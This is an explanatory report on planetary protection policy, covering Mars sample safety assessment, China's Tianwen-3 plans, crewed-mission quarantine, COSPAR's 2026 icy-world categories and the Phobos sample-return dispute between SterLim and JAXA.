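Kminek and colleagues (2022) limited COSPAR's *Sample Safety Assessment Framework* to whether scientists can exclude the presence of Martian life in the sample. COSPAR cites this work for its warning that universal biohazard tests "might not be credible". If scientists found an organism, they could learn what it feeds on and where it can grow, then choose tests to suit it.

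The framework works roughly as follows:

1. Scientists start from the assumption that the sample contains Martian life. Researchers looking for life would normally assume the opposite and demand strong evidence before announcing a discovery.
2. They choose enough small pieces, from suitable places, to represent the whole sample.
3. They run a sequence of tests for signs of life. The tests have to cover organisms that replicate, biological entities that do not replicate by themselves, and biologically active molecules.
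4. They combine the results using Bayesian statistics, a method for updating a probability as evidence comes in. Each negative result makes it less likely that the sample contains life.
5. If the probability falls below an agreed level, the sample can leave containment. Otherwise it goes to a "Hold and Critical Review", in which experts reassess the safety measures and decide what to do next.

Which pieces of a core scientists test can matter more than how good their instruments are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core has a 1 in 100 chance of containing life. If the organisms would be spread evenly and a test on any piece would detect them 90% of the time, two negative results lower the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If the organisms would live in only a few cracks, and a test on any one piece would detect them 10% of the time, two negative results lower it only to about 1 in 120.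 Reaching 1 in 10,000 would then take negative results from 44 pieces, which could use up much of the core.

Kminek and colleagues listed the level at which a sample may leave as an open issue, along with trials on comparable material from Earth. Setting that level is partly a political choice, since it depends on how much risk the public will accept.

NASA and ESA then assembled a team, which developed a more specific protocol between September 2023 and August 2024. McDonnell and colleagues describe the protocol, which the agencies are still considering. Scientists would first measure how much the material varies within and between tubes, to decide how many pieces to test. They would then compare the organic molecules in each tube with the *abiotic baseline*, the mixture that chemistry without life would produce.

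Life on Earth builds large molecules from a small set of components, while non-living chemistry tends to produce a broader mixture. A sample with an unusually narrow selection of molecules, or with long chains of them, would therefore need further study. This method assumes that Martian life is based on carbon, but not that it uses DNA. It also requires knowing what non-living chemistry produces on Mars. *The Abiotic Background as a Central Component* (Teece et al., 2025) identifies this as an area for further research, along with instrument detection limits. The best evidence about Martian chemistry may have to come from the samples themselves.

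If the organic molecules exceed the baseline, scientists would investigate whether they came from Earth, from ancient Martian life or from something recently alive. Clean control samples and records of the microbes in the spacecraft's assembly rooms would help identify contamination. The team recommends sequencing any genetic material or protein fragments directly, without copying DNA first, because copying can amplify traces from Earth and might miss an unfamiliar genetic system. A sequence that matches nothing known might have to count as hazardous until scientists could show otherwise.

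A Mars sample containing ancient remains of life could still be released from containment, because fossils cannot reproduce and old organic matter tends to break into fragments and lose its more reactive parts. In 2025 Joel Hurowitz and colleagues described a potential sign of ancient life in a mudstone that Perseverance had sampled. Even if a laboratory on Earth confirmed it, the sample could leave containment if scientists found no signs of recent life in it.

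The team could not identify a definitive way to tell whether fresh biological material from Mars is alive and able to reproduce. Failure to grow it would not show that it is dead, because most microbes from Earth's own soils do not grow in laboratories. So although the protocol can clear a sample that appears lifeless or long dead, it offers no clear way to release one containing fresh Martian biological material without sterilising it.

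COSPAR's 2026 policy does not yet fully reflect this approach. It still makes "life detection and biohazard testing", or sterilisation, an absolute condition for distributing any of the sample. Under the new protocol, a sample with no signs of life would be released without a separate biohazard test. The agencies would have to argue that showing the absence of life is itself an adequate test for hazards.

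### The NASA-ESA campaign in late 2026

The agencies have samples on Mars but no approved way to bring them back. NASA said in April 2024 that the existing plan could cost up to $11 billion and would not return the samples until 2040. In January 2025 it announced that it was studying two cheaper ways to land the equipment. In January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme but provided $110 million for future Mars missions, which could continue some of the work.

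Cowing (2026), in *Possible News From The Committee on Astrobiology and Planetary Sciences Meeting*, reported on 5 October that the White House budget office had tried to cancel the mission in two successive budgets, and that NASA had not yet revealed its plans for a successor. The delay also affects the safety work, because until NASA chooses a mission, engineers cannot settle the capsule's design and there is no firm deadline for a receiving laboratory to be ready.

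### China's Tianwen-3

China could therefore be the first country to attempt a restricted return from Mars. Tianwen-3 is due to launch in about 2028 on two Long March 5 rockets and return in about 2031, according to the Henan government's *China's Tianwen 3 mission aims to lead in Mars sample return* (2026). Scientific American's *How China Could Win the Race to Return Rocks from Mars* describes plans for the lander to drill up to two metres deep and for a drone to collect more material within about 100 metres of the landing site. Rock two metres down is partly shielded from radiation and from chemicals that destroy organic matter, so it is more likely to preserve signs of ancient life, and anything still living would have a better chance of surviving there.

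China accepts the strictest classification, Category V restricted Earth return, for its Mars sample return project, according to the Lunar Exploration and Space Engineering Center's presentation to COSPAR, *China's Mars Sample Return Mission* (2026). The Center has set up a planetary protection system as a separate part of the project, alongside the systems for the rockets, the spacecraft and the launch and landing sites, and has written a design specification for the mission. David, a space journalist, reports that the outbound spacecraft must meet Category IVb, as COSPAR recommends.

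The State Council of China announced in July 2025 that the laboratory would have both ultra-clean and biosafety areas. According to Mars Daily, it will be in Hefei, in eastern China, and staff will screen the samples for biological hazards before releasing them. David reports that it belongs to the first phase of a new "Deep-Space Science City". In September 2026 the project's chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, was still describing the laboratory as a future project. That leaves about five years to build it, test it and train its staff. In the Apollo programme, the return date arrived before the laboratory was working properly.

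*In search of signs of life on Mars* (2025), a paper by Chinese scientists on the mission's search for life, promises "strict accordance" with COSPAR's policy. But the policy sets neither a particle size for containment nor a probability threshold for releasing a sample, so China could comply fully and still choose looser values than the European Science Foundation or a NASA-ESA team would. Kminek and colleagues designed their framework so that other Mars missions could use it with minor changes. If China used it, its choices would be easier to compare with theirs.

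No outside body has the power to inspect the laboratory. COSPAR's Panel reviews a mission only if the state asks, even though an escape in Hefei could affect every country. Space.com's *China wants to return samples from Mars* reports that some experts are asking whether China's plans should undergo international inspection. The Lowy Institute's *China is bringing Mars to Earth and then the checking begins* suggests a more cooperative approach, with China making its safety checks visible and inviting foreign specialists to take part. The same arguments would apply to an American laboratory.

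### Astronauts who have to come home

A crewed mission cannot follow the rules for samples, because engineers cannot seal a crew in several containers, sterilise them or leave them in space, as they can with a rock.

COSPAR says that crewed missions should not have weaker planetary protection goals than robotic ones, and it ranks protecting Earth from back contamination as the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration. It also acknowledges that a crew on the surface cannot do everything inside closed systems. Dust will come in on suits and through airlocks, and the astronauts will breathe some of it, which makes them part of the chain of contact with Mars.

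COSPAR's guidelines therefore try to limit what the crew encounters. Robots should examine any uncharacterised site before people enter it. Pristine samples from such sites, or from special regions, should stay under the restricted-return rules even when astronauts collect them. One crew member should be primarily responsible for planetary protection measures that affect the crew. The mission should also be able to quarantine astronauts during and after the flight.

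Quarantine would be more informative than it was for Apollo, because the trip home from Mars takes months rather than days. If a Martian microbe caused a fast-acting disease, the crew would probably fall ill long before reaching Earth. But even healthy astronauts could carry an organism that harms only plants or ocean life. If an astronaut did fall ill, doctors might struggle to tell a Martian infection from an ordinary one, because people carry vast numbers of microbes and spaceflight can weaken the immune system.

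The hardest decision would be what to do if no one could tell whether a crew returning from Mars was contaminated. COSPAR recommends abandoning a sample whose containment may have failed, but its guidelines for crews contain no such instruction. During Apollo, NASA put astronauts' lives ahead of containment, and a government would almost certainly do so again. The main safeguard therefore has to be evidence, gathered before the crew leaves Earth, that the landing site is safe.

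Robotic sample return could supply some of that evidence. *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration* (2025) argues for using returned samples to identify hazards and resources for later missions. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, support "assured containment" for all unsterilised Martian material until scientists understand better whether future samples might contain unknown microbes. Applied literally, that principle would rule out a crewed return before then, since the astronauts would bring some dust home. Even if the samples were lifeless, a few tubes from a dry crater would reveal little about buried ice hundreds of kilometres away, where a crew might want to land for the water.

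NASA has not yet worked out how to apply these principles. In March 2026, Benardini and colleagues wrote that the tools NASA still needs include methods for breaking the chain of contact with a crew and for assessing the safety of the biosphere. In a September 2026 directive, which Cowing published, Isaacman gave crewed exploration of Mars as a reason to modernise the rules. The directive's only numerical limit is on contamination of other worlds, and it does not explain how a crew exposed to Mars could safely return to Earth.

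## Icy moons, Ceres and Venus: how new evidence moves a body between categories

Mars has been in the protected categories since COSPAR created them in 1984. The icy moons of Jupiter and Saturn became a serious concern later, when spacecraft data pointed to oceans under their ice.

NASA's Galileo spacecraft orbited Jupiter from 1995 to 2003. Its magnetic measurements near Europa are consistent with a layer of salty water beneath the surface, which would conduct electricity and respond to Jupiter's changing magnetic field. In 2005 the Cassini spacecraft discovered plumes rising from cracks near the south pole of Enceladus, a moon only 500 kilometres across.

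An ocean alone does not put a moon in Category III or IV. Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, may have an ocean about three times the size of Europa's, but Doran, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Planetary Protection of Icy Worlds*, noted that there is no clear evidence that it connects to the surface. Europa's surface shows signs of exchange with the water below, and Enceladus's plumes come from inside the moon, so microbes from a spacecraft might be able to reach the water by the same routes.

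According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012), the rules for these moons began in 2000, when a US committee could not agree on how to extend COSPAR's categories to Europa. The committee instead proposed that each mission have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever putting a living Earth organism into Europa's ocean. COSPAR held two workshops in 2009 on applying this approach to other icy bodies and adopted the resulting rules in March 2011. Under those rules, flybys and orbiters of Europa and Enceladus were in Category III and landers were in Category IV, with the 1 in 10,000 limit on each mission.

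The 2012 committee traced that figure to COSPAR's 1964 resolution and called it "apparently arbitrary". It kept the limit because the figure was cautious and the Viking and Juno missions had shown that engineers could meet it. The committee also arbitrarily assumed that exploration would last 1,000 years. It thought 100 years was too short because missions to the outer planets take decades, and it saw no sound basis for 10,000 years or more. One mission per decade would make 100 missions over that period. If each had the maximum risk allowed by the limit, their combined chance of contaminating the moon would be about 1 in 100.

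### The asterisk in Category II

COSPAR applied the same limit to Ganymede, Titan, Triton, Pluto, Pluto's moon Charon, and any object more than half as wide as Pluto in the Kuiper belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. These bodies were in Category II*, where the asterisk meant that the category was provisional. Each mission team had to analyse whether there was liquid water under the surface and whether microbes could reach it, and show that the chance of introducing one living organism was below 1 in 10,000.

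In the editorial to its 2026 policy, COSPAR called this process "cumbersome" and acknowledged that many found it unclear. A Titan lander fell in Category II, which usually requires little beyond paperwork, but a note added much the same calculation as Category III requires. COSPAR had also set the 1,000-year period only for Europa and Enceladus, so a Ganymede team had a limit on probability but no equally clear limit on time. Callisto had no asterisk, although it may have an ocean too.

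The size rule also caused confusion. Makemake, a dwarf planet in the Kuiper belt, is about 60% as wide as Pluto, so it should have been Category II*. But Doran and colleagues, reviewing the rules for COSPAR's own Panel, listed it as ordinary Category II.

### What changed in 2026

COSPAR removed the asterisk and defined an *icy world* as a nearly round body whose outermost layer is mostly water ice by volume. The definition ignores thin coatings, so Titan qualifies despite the organic material on its surface. It excludes comets and other small, irregular bodies. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds. The Panel preferred this term to "ocean worlds" because Earth microbes might be able to live in slush or warm ice without an ocean.

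Flybys and orbiters of any icy world now start in Category III, and landers start in Category IV. A team can move its mission to Category II by showing that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching material warmer than −28 °C within the 1,000-year period. The team must consider the chance of hitting the target or another nearby moon of interest, assume the worst conditions for an impact, and estimate how quickly material could move down through the ice. Heat from the crash counts only if it opens a route to naturally warm ice.

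| Body | Before 2026 | Starting point since January 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europa, Enceladus | III or IV | III or IV | Signs of exchange between the interior and the surface |
| Ganymede, Titan | II* | III or IV | Deep oceans, with no clear route down |
| Callisto | II | III or IV | Possible ocean about 100 kilometres down |
| Ceres | II | III or IV | Salty liquid at depth and recent salt deposits |
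| Venus | II | II | Clouds too dry and acidic for known organisms |

The 1,000 years run from the start of this century, not from each launch.

In *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), the Panel's members proposed counting microbes that reach the warm ice. The final test for Category II instead counts any spacecraft part, whether or not it carries microbes, so a team cannot pass it by cleaning the spacecraft.

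Cleaning matters in the second stage of the calculation, which Doran and colleagues explained in *Proposed updates to the COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to icy worlds* (2026). A mission that stays in Category III or IV must show that the chance of a *living organism* reaching warm material is below 1 in 10,000. At this stage the team can account for how many microbes are on board at launch and how many would die from radiation or on impact.

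### Why temperature replaced liquid water

The older rules for Europa and Enceladus focused on liquid water, which is a poor guide to where Earth organisms could grow. Some brines stay liquid below −40 °C but contain so much salt that organisms cannot use the water, as in Antarctica's Don Juan Pond, which is rich in calcium chloride. Relatively warm ice on Earth can support microbes even though it is mostly solid.

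COSPAR set the temperature limit at −28 °C, which leaves a 10-degree margin below −18 °C, the coldest temperature at which scientists have recorded microbes multiplying. COSPAR also has a limit for water activity, but the water activity of ice at −28 °C is well above it, so the Panel decided that the temperature limit alone was enough for icy worlds.

This makes the rule stricter in one respect, because a spacecraft part reaches warm ice before it reaches the ocean. Doran and colleagues used an example model in which Enceladus's ice shell is 5 kilometres thick and reaches −28 °C at a depth of 4 kilometres. The last kilometre of ice therefore counts as a place that missions must avoid.

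### A worked example

Suppose an orbiter has a 2% chance of crashing into an icy moon within the 1,000-year period. If it crashes, there is a 0.1% chance that some part of it will reach warm ice in the time that remains. Multiplying the two gives:

0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

That is a fifth of the limit, so the mission qualifies for Category II. The table compares it with three other cases. All the numbers are illustrative.

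| Mission | Chance of reaching the surface | Chance of then reaching warm ice | Combined chance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiter, thick ice | 2% | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | II |
| Orbiter, fractured ice | 2% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 | III |
| Lander, thick ice | 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | IV |
| Flyby, unknown ice | 0.005% | Assumed to be 100% | 1 in 20,000 | II |

With the same ice, the first orbiter's risk is low enough but the lander's is too high, because the lander is certain to reach the surface. To meet the Category IV limit, the lander team would have to show that the chance of any organism surviving to reach the warm ice is below 10%. The flyby team doesn't need to know anything about the ice, because the spacecraft's trajectory alone keeps the risk low enough.

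The weakest part of the estimate is the chance of transport through the ice, which nobody can measure directly. If experts could only place it between 0.01% and 1%, the first orbiter's combined chance would be between 1 in 500,000 and 1 in 5,000, a range that includes the limit.

The 2012 National Academies committee objected to this kind of calculation for that reason. It added that the factors are often not independent. For example, if failed orbiters tended to crash near the most fractured ice, using the average chance of transport for the whole moon would underestimate the risk. The result also depends on which factors are included. NASA's Juno mission to Jupiter met the 1 in 10,000 limit only after a factor was added for the chance of microbes surviving a high-speed crash into Europa.

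The committee wanted to replace the multiplication with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the body lacks liquid water or a source of chemical energy. A single reassuring answer would exempt a mission from further measures. Otherwise, engineers would have to heat the whole spacecraft above 110 °C for 30 hours. COSPAR kept the multiplication, but its new test for Category II closely resembles the committee's fifth question, about the chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years.

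### JUICE at Ganymede and Europa

The European Space Agency launched JUICE, the Jupiter Icy Moons Explorer, in April 2023. It should reach Jupiter in July 2031, fly past Europa twice in 2032 and enter orbit around Ganymede in 2034. JUICE follows the older rules because the 2026 policy does not apply to missions already under way, but its team had to solve the same problems.

JUICE will end its mission by crashing into Ganymede, so the case for Category II there depends on what happens after the impact. In 2013 Olivier Grasset and colleagues examined a range of impact conditions and found that material would take at least 7,000 years, seven times the protected period, to reach ice warmer than −28 °C. COSPAR now cites the study as an example for other teams.

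Europa has no comparable barrier that the team could rely on. According to Witasse, Sarri and colleagues (2026), in *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission*, engineers avoided lengthy contamination analyses by keeping the chance of hitting Europa below 1 in 10,000. They added the short-term risk, such as a fault just before a flyby, to the risk that a dead spacecraft would drift into the moon within 1,000 years. This met the Category III limit without assumptions about how many microbes would survive.

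The same result would also satisfy the 2026 test for Category II, since a spacecraft that misses Europa cannot reach its warm ice. COSPAR still expects missions to Europa and Enceladus to stay in Categories III and IV, because possible shallow water and plumes make the test very hard to pass. The test is certainly that hard for a lander, but a distant flyby might pass based on its trajectory alone.

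NASA's Europa Clipper, designed to fly past Europa many times, is also in Category III. *Rethinking planetary protection* gives the spacecraft's estimated chance of contaminating Europa as 2.25 in 100,000, a little under a quarter of the limit.

### Dragonfly at Titan

Dragonfly is a NASA rotorcraft that will fly between sites on Titan, Saturn's largest moon. It is due to launch no earlier than July 2028 and arrive in December 2034. NASA assigned it Category II in October 2022.

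Titan's surface is at −179 °C, and its ocean lies under roughly 100 kilometres of ice. The main worry is that Dragonfly's power source, which uses heat from decaying plutonium, could break loose, melt its way down and carry microbes with it. Turtle (2024) explained in *The Dragonfly Mission to Titan* that ice this cold conducts heat away so well that the source would lose most of its heat long before it reached the ocean. If the source were buried in insulating material, small pockets on its surface might stay habitable for one or two half-lives of the plutonium, about 90 to 175 years, before freezing.

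Another possible route is a *cryovolcano*, which erupts water or slush instead of molten rock. Radar images of just under half of Titan show only one good candidate, about 7,000 kilometres from the landing area. Turtle put the chance that it is active at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that surface material would then be drawn deep into the moon at perhaps 1 in 1,000, with a question mark beside the second figure. Together they give 1 in a million. If both guesses were ten times too low, the result would be 1 in 10,000, and the small chance of microbes reaching the volcano would lower it further.

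NASA also asked for an independent review. In *Dragonfly Planetary Protection Categorization Independent Review*, Green, Lopes and colleagues (2023) found no reason to change the category but made ten findings about the supporting case. They were not convinced that liquid methane flowing underground could be ruled out as a route, and they wanted the team to consider rivers as well as wind. They also warned that wind or rivers could concentrate Dragonfly's microbes in one place, where a later mission might mistake them for signs of life even if none of them had grown.

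The reviewers' most important finding for the 2026 rules is that a layer of warmer, slowly moving ice might begin only 7 to 40 kilometres down and could be habitable. Lorenz and colleagues concluded in *Planetary protection considerations for Dragonfly at Titan* (2026) that the chance of contaminating the ocean is much less than 1 in 10,000. A future Titan mission would have to show the same for the warmer ice above it. It may well be able to, since even 7 kilometres of very cold ice is a formidable barrier, but the distance to the ocean would no longer be sufficient evidence.

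Dragonfly must be kept clean even though it is a Category II mission. According to *Planetary Protection for Dragonfly* (Pontefract, 2025), its strictest cleanliness rules come from its mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules. No single organic compound from Earth may exceed 50 parts per billion on the surfaces that touch samples.

### Ceres: an icy world by choice

Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, was in ordinary Category II until 2026. NASA's Dawn spacecraft orbited it from 2015 to 2018 and found bright salt deposits in Occator crater, some less than 2 million years old. The salts probably came from brine deep underground.

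The Panel's members at first left Ceres out of the definition because it was unclear whether ice makes up most of its outer layer. Neveu (2024), in *Thoughts on suggestions by COSPAR PPP to update the PP policy*, asked what would be lost by lowering the threshold to 20% ice so that Ceres qualified, or whether it should count as a small body instead. COSPAR kept the majority-ice definition but included Ceres, calling this "a conservative approach". It acknowledged that parts of the surface may not be mostly ice, but said most specialists think the outer layer as a whole is.

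Temperature is a less reliable guide on Ceres than on the icy moons. Castillo-Rogez, Quick and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Planetary Protection Requirements for Future Exploration of Ceres* that the deep brines are at about −23 ± 5 °C. That range is almost entirely above the −28 °C limit, so a rule based on temperature alone treats the brines as potentially habitable, even though they may be too salty for Earth organisms.

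Castillo-Rogez and colleagues judged Category II suitable for landers on 99% of Ceres's surface but did not settle on a category for Occator crater. Cracks there are up to 300 metres wide, and reviewers worried that debris from a failed landing could fall into one and reach the brine. Occator is also the most interesting place to land, and five of the six mission concepts in the study included it. The sixth had not chosen a site.

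The study relayed a reviewer's advice to restrict samples returned from anywhere on Ceres, because nobody could show that salts from Occator had not scattered across the surface. The Panel had also considered restricting samples from every icy world, but COSPAR instead applied the six-question test to those samples.

### The European review

The European Space Agency asked the European Science Foundation to review the Panel's proposals before COSPAR adopted them. In *Review of the COSPAR Planetary Protection Update for Icy Worlds Exploration*, Tobie, Bouquet and colleagues (2025) supported the proposed limits for temperature and water activity and agreed that missions should start in Category III. They noted that some organisms may stay active below those limits without multiplying, and wanted COSPAR to review the limits regularly.

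They preferred a definition covering bodies that have a global layer rich in water ice and could have had enough heat to keep water liquid for long periods. It would have included Titan and Ceres without separate explanation. COSPAR kept the Panel's definition, which is easier to apply to a distant body whose thermal history is unknown, but Ceres then needed its own paragraph.

The reviewers' most serious warning was that contamination could reach an ocean in less than 1,000 years, as newer models suggest, through the cracks on Enceladus or the broken terrain on Europa. This supports COSPAR's reluctance to release missions to those two moons. The reviewers also worried about organic contamination and asked for detailed inventories of both organic and inorganic materials, while COSPAR asks only for organic ones.

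### Venus: no change

Scientists also took new interest in whether Venus could host life, but it stayed in Category II. In 2020 a team led by Jane Greaves reported signs in its clouds of phosphine, a gas that microbes produce on Earth. Other astronomers disputed the detection. The launch company Rocket Lab and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were planning a private probe to study the clouds. COSPAR's Panel reviewed the rules for Venus and published its conclusions in 2023.

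Venus's surface, at about 460 °C, is far too hot for any known organism, so the question was whether microbes could grow in the cooler clouds. In *COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*, Coustenis, Doran and Hedman (2025) summarised the finding that the clouds are orders of magnitude drier and more acidic than any known Earth organism can tolerate. The Panel therefore saw no need for extra measures on orbiters, probes or landers. Even if astronomers confirmed phosphine in the clouds, that conclusion would not change, because the gas's origin would be unknown and the clouds would still be too dry.

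One objection is that conditions may vary. Some scientists have suggested that ammonia neutralises part of the acid in cloud droplets, but this would not supply the missing water.

A stronger objection concerns samples. COSPAR allows unrestricted return from Venus, which presumes that the planet has no native life. The limits of Earth organisms are good evidence about whether our microbes could grow there, but weaker evidence about life that evolved on Venus. Doran and colleagues refused to use the temperature limit to decide on sample return from icy worlds because nobody knows what native organisms could survive. The objection does not hold for rocks from the surface of Venus, which is too hot for native life as well. For cloud droplets, the case for unrestricted return depends on assuming that any life there would need far more water than the clouds contain.

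### Who has to make the case

The old rules already required mission teams to justify Category II for Ganymede or Titan. The change is bigger for bodies that were in Category II without an asterisk. Doran and colleagues list 19 of these, and Ceres brings the total to 20. Missions to these bodies once needed no special analysis, but now stay in Category III or IV unless the team can show that the risk is low enough.

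Anyone who wants stricter controls on Venus missions would need evidence that the planet's clouds are much wetter and less acidic than scientists think. A mission to Venus can therefore go ahead under light controls while the debate about its clouds continues, but uncertainty about an icy world counts against the mission.

That may be excessive for some icy worlds. The 2012 US committee thought only Europa, Enceladus and Triton raised special concerns and considered the rest a minimal risk. But Tobie and colleagues found that scientists' knowledge of the moons of Uranus, which no spacecraft has visited since 1986, still has large gaps. A flyby team could make its case by keeping its spacecraft well clear of the moons. A lander team would have to describe the interior of a moon that nobody has studied up close, or accept Category IV controls.

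## 2011 to 2026: the dispute over samples from Phobos

The difficulty with Phobos, the larger of Mars's two small moons, is the material that has fallen onto it. Phobos is about 22 kilometres across and orbits roughly 6,000 kilometres above Mars. It may be a captured asteroid or debris from a giant collision with the planet. Scientists do not expect it to have life of its own, and the US task group of 1998 saw no need to contain its samples.

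Asteroids that hit Mars throw rock off the planet, and some of that rock lands on Phobos. The National Academies' *Planetary Protection Classification of Sample Return Missions from the Martian Moons* (2019) cites one model in which Martian material makes up about 250 parts per million of the moon's upper soil. A 100-gram sample would then contain about 25 milligrams of Martian material. COSPAR restricts Martian material by name, so a sample from a lifeless moon could fall under the strictest rules. The same problem applies to samples from Deimos, the smaller and more distant moon.

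### Phobos-Grunt

Russia planned to bring back soil from Phobos with its Phobos-Grunt mission. Conley (2011), then NASA's planetary protection officer, described the mission's classification in *Planetary Protection for Phobos-Grunt*. In 2002, the Russian space agency had asked the country's Institute for Medical-Biological Problems to review the mission. The return was classified as Category V, unrestricted, on the basis of the six questions.

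The project still planned to seal the capsule tightly and keep the samples under strict containment, because a 1999 Russian public health law required these measures, which went beyond COSPAR's requirements. The mission was in Category III for its outbound journey, like any Mars orbiter, and its engineers calculated a 99.79% chance that the spacecraft would not hit Mars within 50 years.

The classification came before anyone had good figures for the Martian material on Mars's moons. Conley reported in May 2011 that NASA was paying for a study of how much rock had reached them, from which craters and how long ago. Phobos-Grunt launched later that year but never left Earth orbit, and it fell back without testing the classification or the containment.

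### The limit for Japan's mission

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) then began planning Martian Moons eXploration (MMX), which would also return samples from Phobos. JAXA based the design on its two Hayabusa asteroid missions, both unrestricted returns. Restricted return would have required a costly redesign to contain the samples and break the chain of contact, and a new receiving laboratory.

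To avoid this, JAXA had to show that the chance of an uncontained sample including even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres or more was below one in a million. If it could not, the National Academies saw three options: redesign the mission, cancel it or change the requirement.

The figures came from the European Science Foundation's advice on Mars samples, where they limited the chance of a particle escaping from containment. For MMX, they became a limit on what the sample could contain. The official standing of this limit was unclear. The Japanese team's *Assessment of the probability of microbial contamination for sample return* (2019) attributes it to a strong recommendation from COSPAR's Panel, but the National Academies noted that neither COSPAR nor NASA had formally adopted it.

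### The European experiments

In 2014 the European Space Agency (ESA) commissioned a study called SterLim, short for "sterilisation limits", from a group led by Manish Patel of Britain's Open University. The group tested a virus and three kinds of bacteria, including *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which is known for surviving radiation.

For the impact tests, the group put microbes into a hole in the back of a 3-millimetre-wide basalt cylinder, then fired the cylinder from a gas gun into imitation Phobos soil at 0.5 to 1.8 kilometres per second. Survival at any one speed varied by many orders of magnitude. Overall, the group estimated that about 10% of microbes survive impacts below 2 kilometres per second.

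For the radiation tests, it dried the microbes on aluminium, froze them to −80 °C and exposed them to up to 5 million rads of gamma rays. It also ran heat tests, which the Japanese team drew on for its own model. In that model, any part of a rock counted as sterile after more than half a second above 500 °C.

### The Japanese model

JAXA's team, led by Kazuhisa Fujita, relied mainly on computer simulation. The team looked for Martian craters more than 10 kilometres wide and less than 10 million years old, and found five. It then simulated the impacts that could have made them and the path of the ejected rock to the moons. Kurosawa, Genda and colleagues (2019) published the second half of this work, on what happens to microbes after they arrive. To estimate how many microbes survive landing, the team fitted a curve to SterLim's results instead of firing microbes itself.

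The two groups agreed that large impacts deliver most of the Martian material on Phobos. They also agreed that radiation has sterilised anything that arrived more than a million years ago. The most recent large delivery came from Zunil, a crater 10 kilometres wide and roughly a million years old. On many other points they differed widely, as the National Academies set out:

| Estimate | SterLim | JAXA team |
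|---|---|---|
| Living microbes per kilogram of Martian rock | 100,000 to 10 billion | 100 million |
| Martian rock reaching Phobos | 1.6 million kg | 50 million kg |
| Microbes surviving launch from Mars | 100%, since the study did not model this step | 10% |
| Microbes surviving the landing on Phobos | About 10%, below 2 km per second | About 0.01% |
| Rock staying where it first lands | About 80% | 22% for Zunil |
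| Where the rock ends up | Near the surface | Partly in layers a metre thick under small craters, the rest in a film under 0.1 mm thick |

Nobody knows whether Mars has any life, so both groups used microbial densities from Earth. They took their upper figures from the Atacama Desert in Chile, and the Japanese team also looked at measurements from Antarctica.

A rough calculation with the Japanese figures shows how much depends on these estimates. The team put the Martian share of Phobos soil from Zunil at no more than about 100 parts per million. A 100-gram sample would then hold 10 milligrams of Martian rock, which would have carried 1,000 living microbes before the impact. If 1 in 10 survives the launch, 1 in 10,000 the landing and 1 in 10,000 the radiation, the expected number still alive is:

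1,000 × 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, or one in a million

That is exactly the limit, but whether the sample passes depends on which plausible number one chooses. The result is 1 in 1,000 with SterLim's figure for landing, and a few in 100 million with the number of cells that researchers have counted in Antarctic permafrost.

### Two teams, two recommendations

SterLim first recommended unrestricted return, then changed its recommendation to restricted. It had originally treated Martian rock as arriving at a steady rate. Its later analysis of individual impacts raised the concern that a large, recent impact, whose crater nobody had identified, could have delivered a burst of fresh material.

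The concern makes sense because radiation kills microbes exponentially:

N = N<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

Here N<sub>0</sub> is the initial number of microbes, N is the number alive after time t, and τ is a constant, about 108,000 years for microbes buried on Phobos. About 1 in 10,000 microbes is alive after a million years. About 40% are alive after 100,000 years, which is some 4,000 times as many. SterLim called for more than 99.9999% confidence that all the large craters were old. For Deimos, it assessed the risk as within the limit if Martian rock contained few microbes.

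JAXA's team told the reviewers that the uncertainties were too large to say whether the probability was above or below one in a million. It recommended unrestricted return anyway, arguing that far more Martian material reaches Earth naturally as meteorites.

### What the joint review found wrong

NASA and ESA asked for an independent review in 2016. The US National Academies and the European Science Foundation formed a joint committee, which had to recommend either restricted or unrestricted Earth return for samples from Phobos and Deimos.

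The committee criticized the experiments. At the higher speeds, gas in the gun may have exceeded 500 °C, hot enough to kill microbes before they hit the target. The impact could also have thrown microbes off the back of the cylinder, so the group may have counted some as dead that were only lost. In the radiation tests, the aluminium probably added to the damage. All three flaws would make microbes look easier to kill than they are, so a safety estimate based on the results would understate the risk.

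The gun tests also stopped at 1.8 kilometres per second, although the study's specification called for 4.5. JAXA's team calculated that most Martian rocks hit the moons at about 1 to 20 kilometres per second, so the team's curve extended far beyond the data. The National Academies called such extrapolation "ill-advised", and SterLim's own scientists told the committee that the Japanese generalisations were unfounded. The estimate that only 0.01% of microbes survive the landing is therefore one of the weakest in the calculation above, and the result is very sensitive to it.

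The committee could not explain why the two estimates of rock reaching Phobos differed about thirtyfold. It noted that the Japanese simulations ignored the strength and porosity of the rock, and that the team had checked them against a single experiment with plastic. It also objected that colony counts underestimate microbial density because they miss many cells. It still considered the assumed densities very cautious, partly because microbes on the Atacama's surface depend on photosynthesis, which is unlikely on Mars.

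Both groups had also left out drying. Sunlight repeatedly warms the surface of Phobos above the freezing point of water, which in a vacuum dries out and kills even the hardiest microbes within months. The committee called the omission significant and made drying one of three grounds for its recommendation.

That argument does not cover the whole sample, however. According to the National Academies, the temperature swings matter in roughly the top centimetre and have little effect below 2 centimetres. One of MMX's two sampling devices blows soil up from the top centimetre, but the other takes cores from more than 2 centimetres down, where drying offers little protection.

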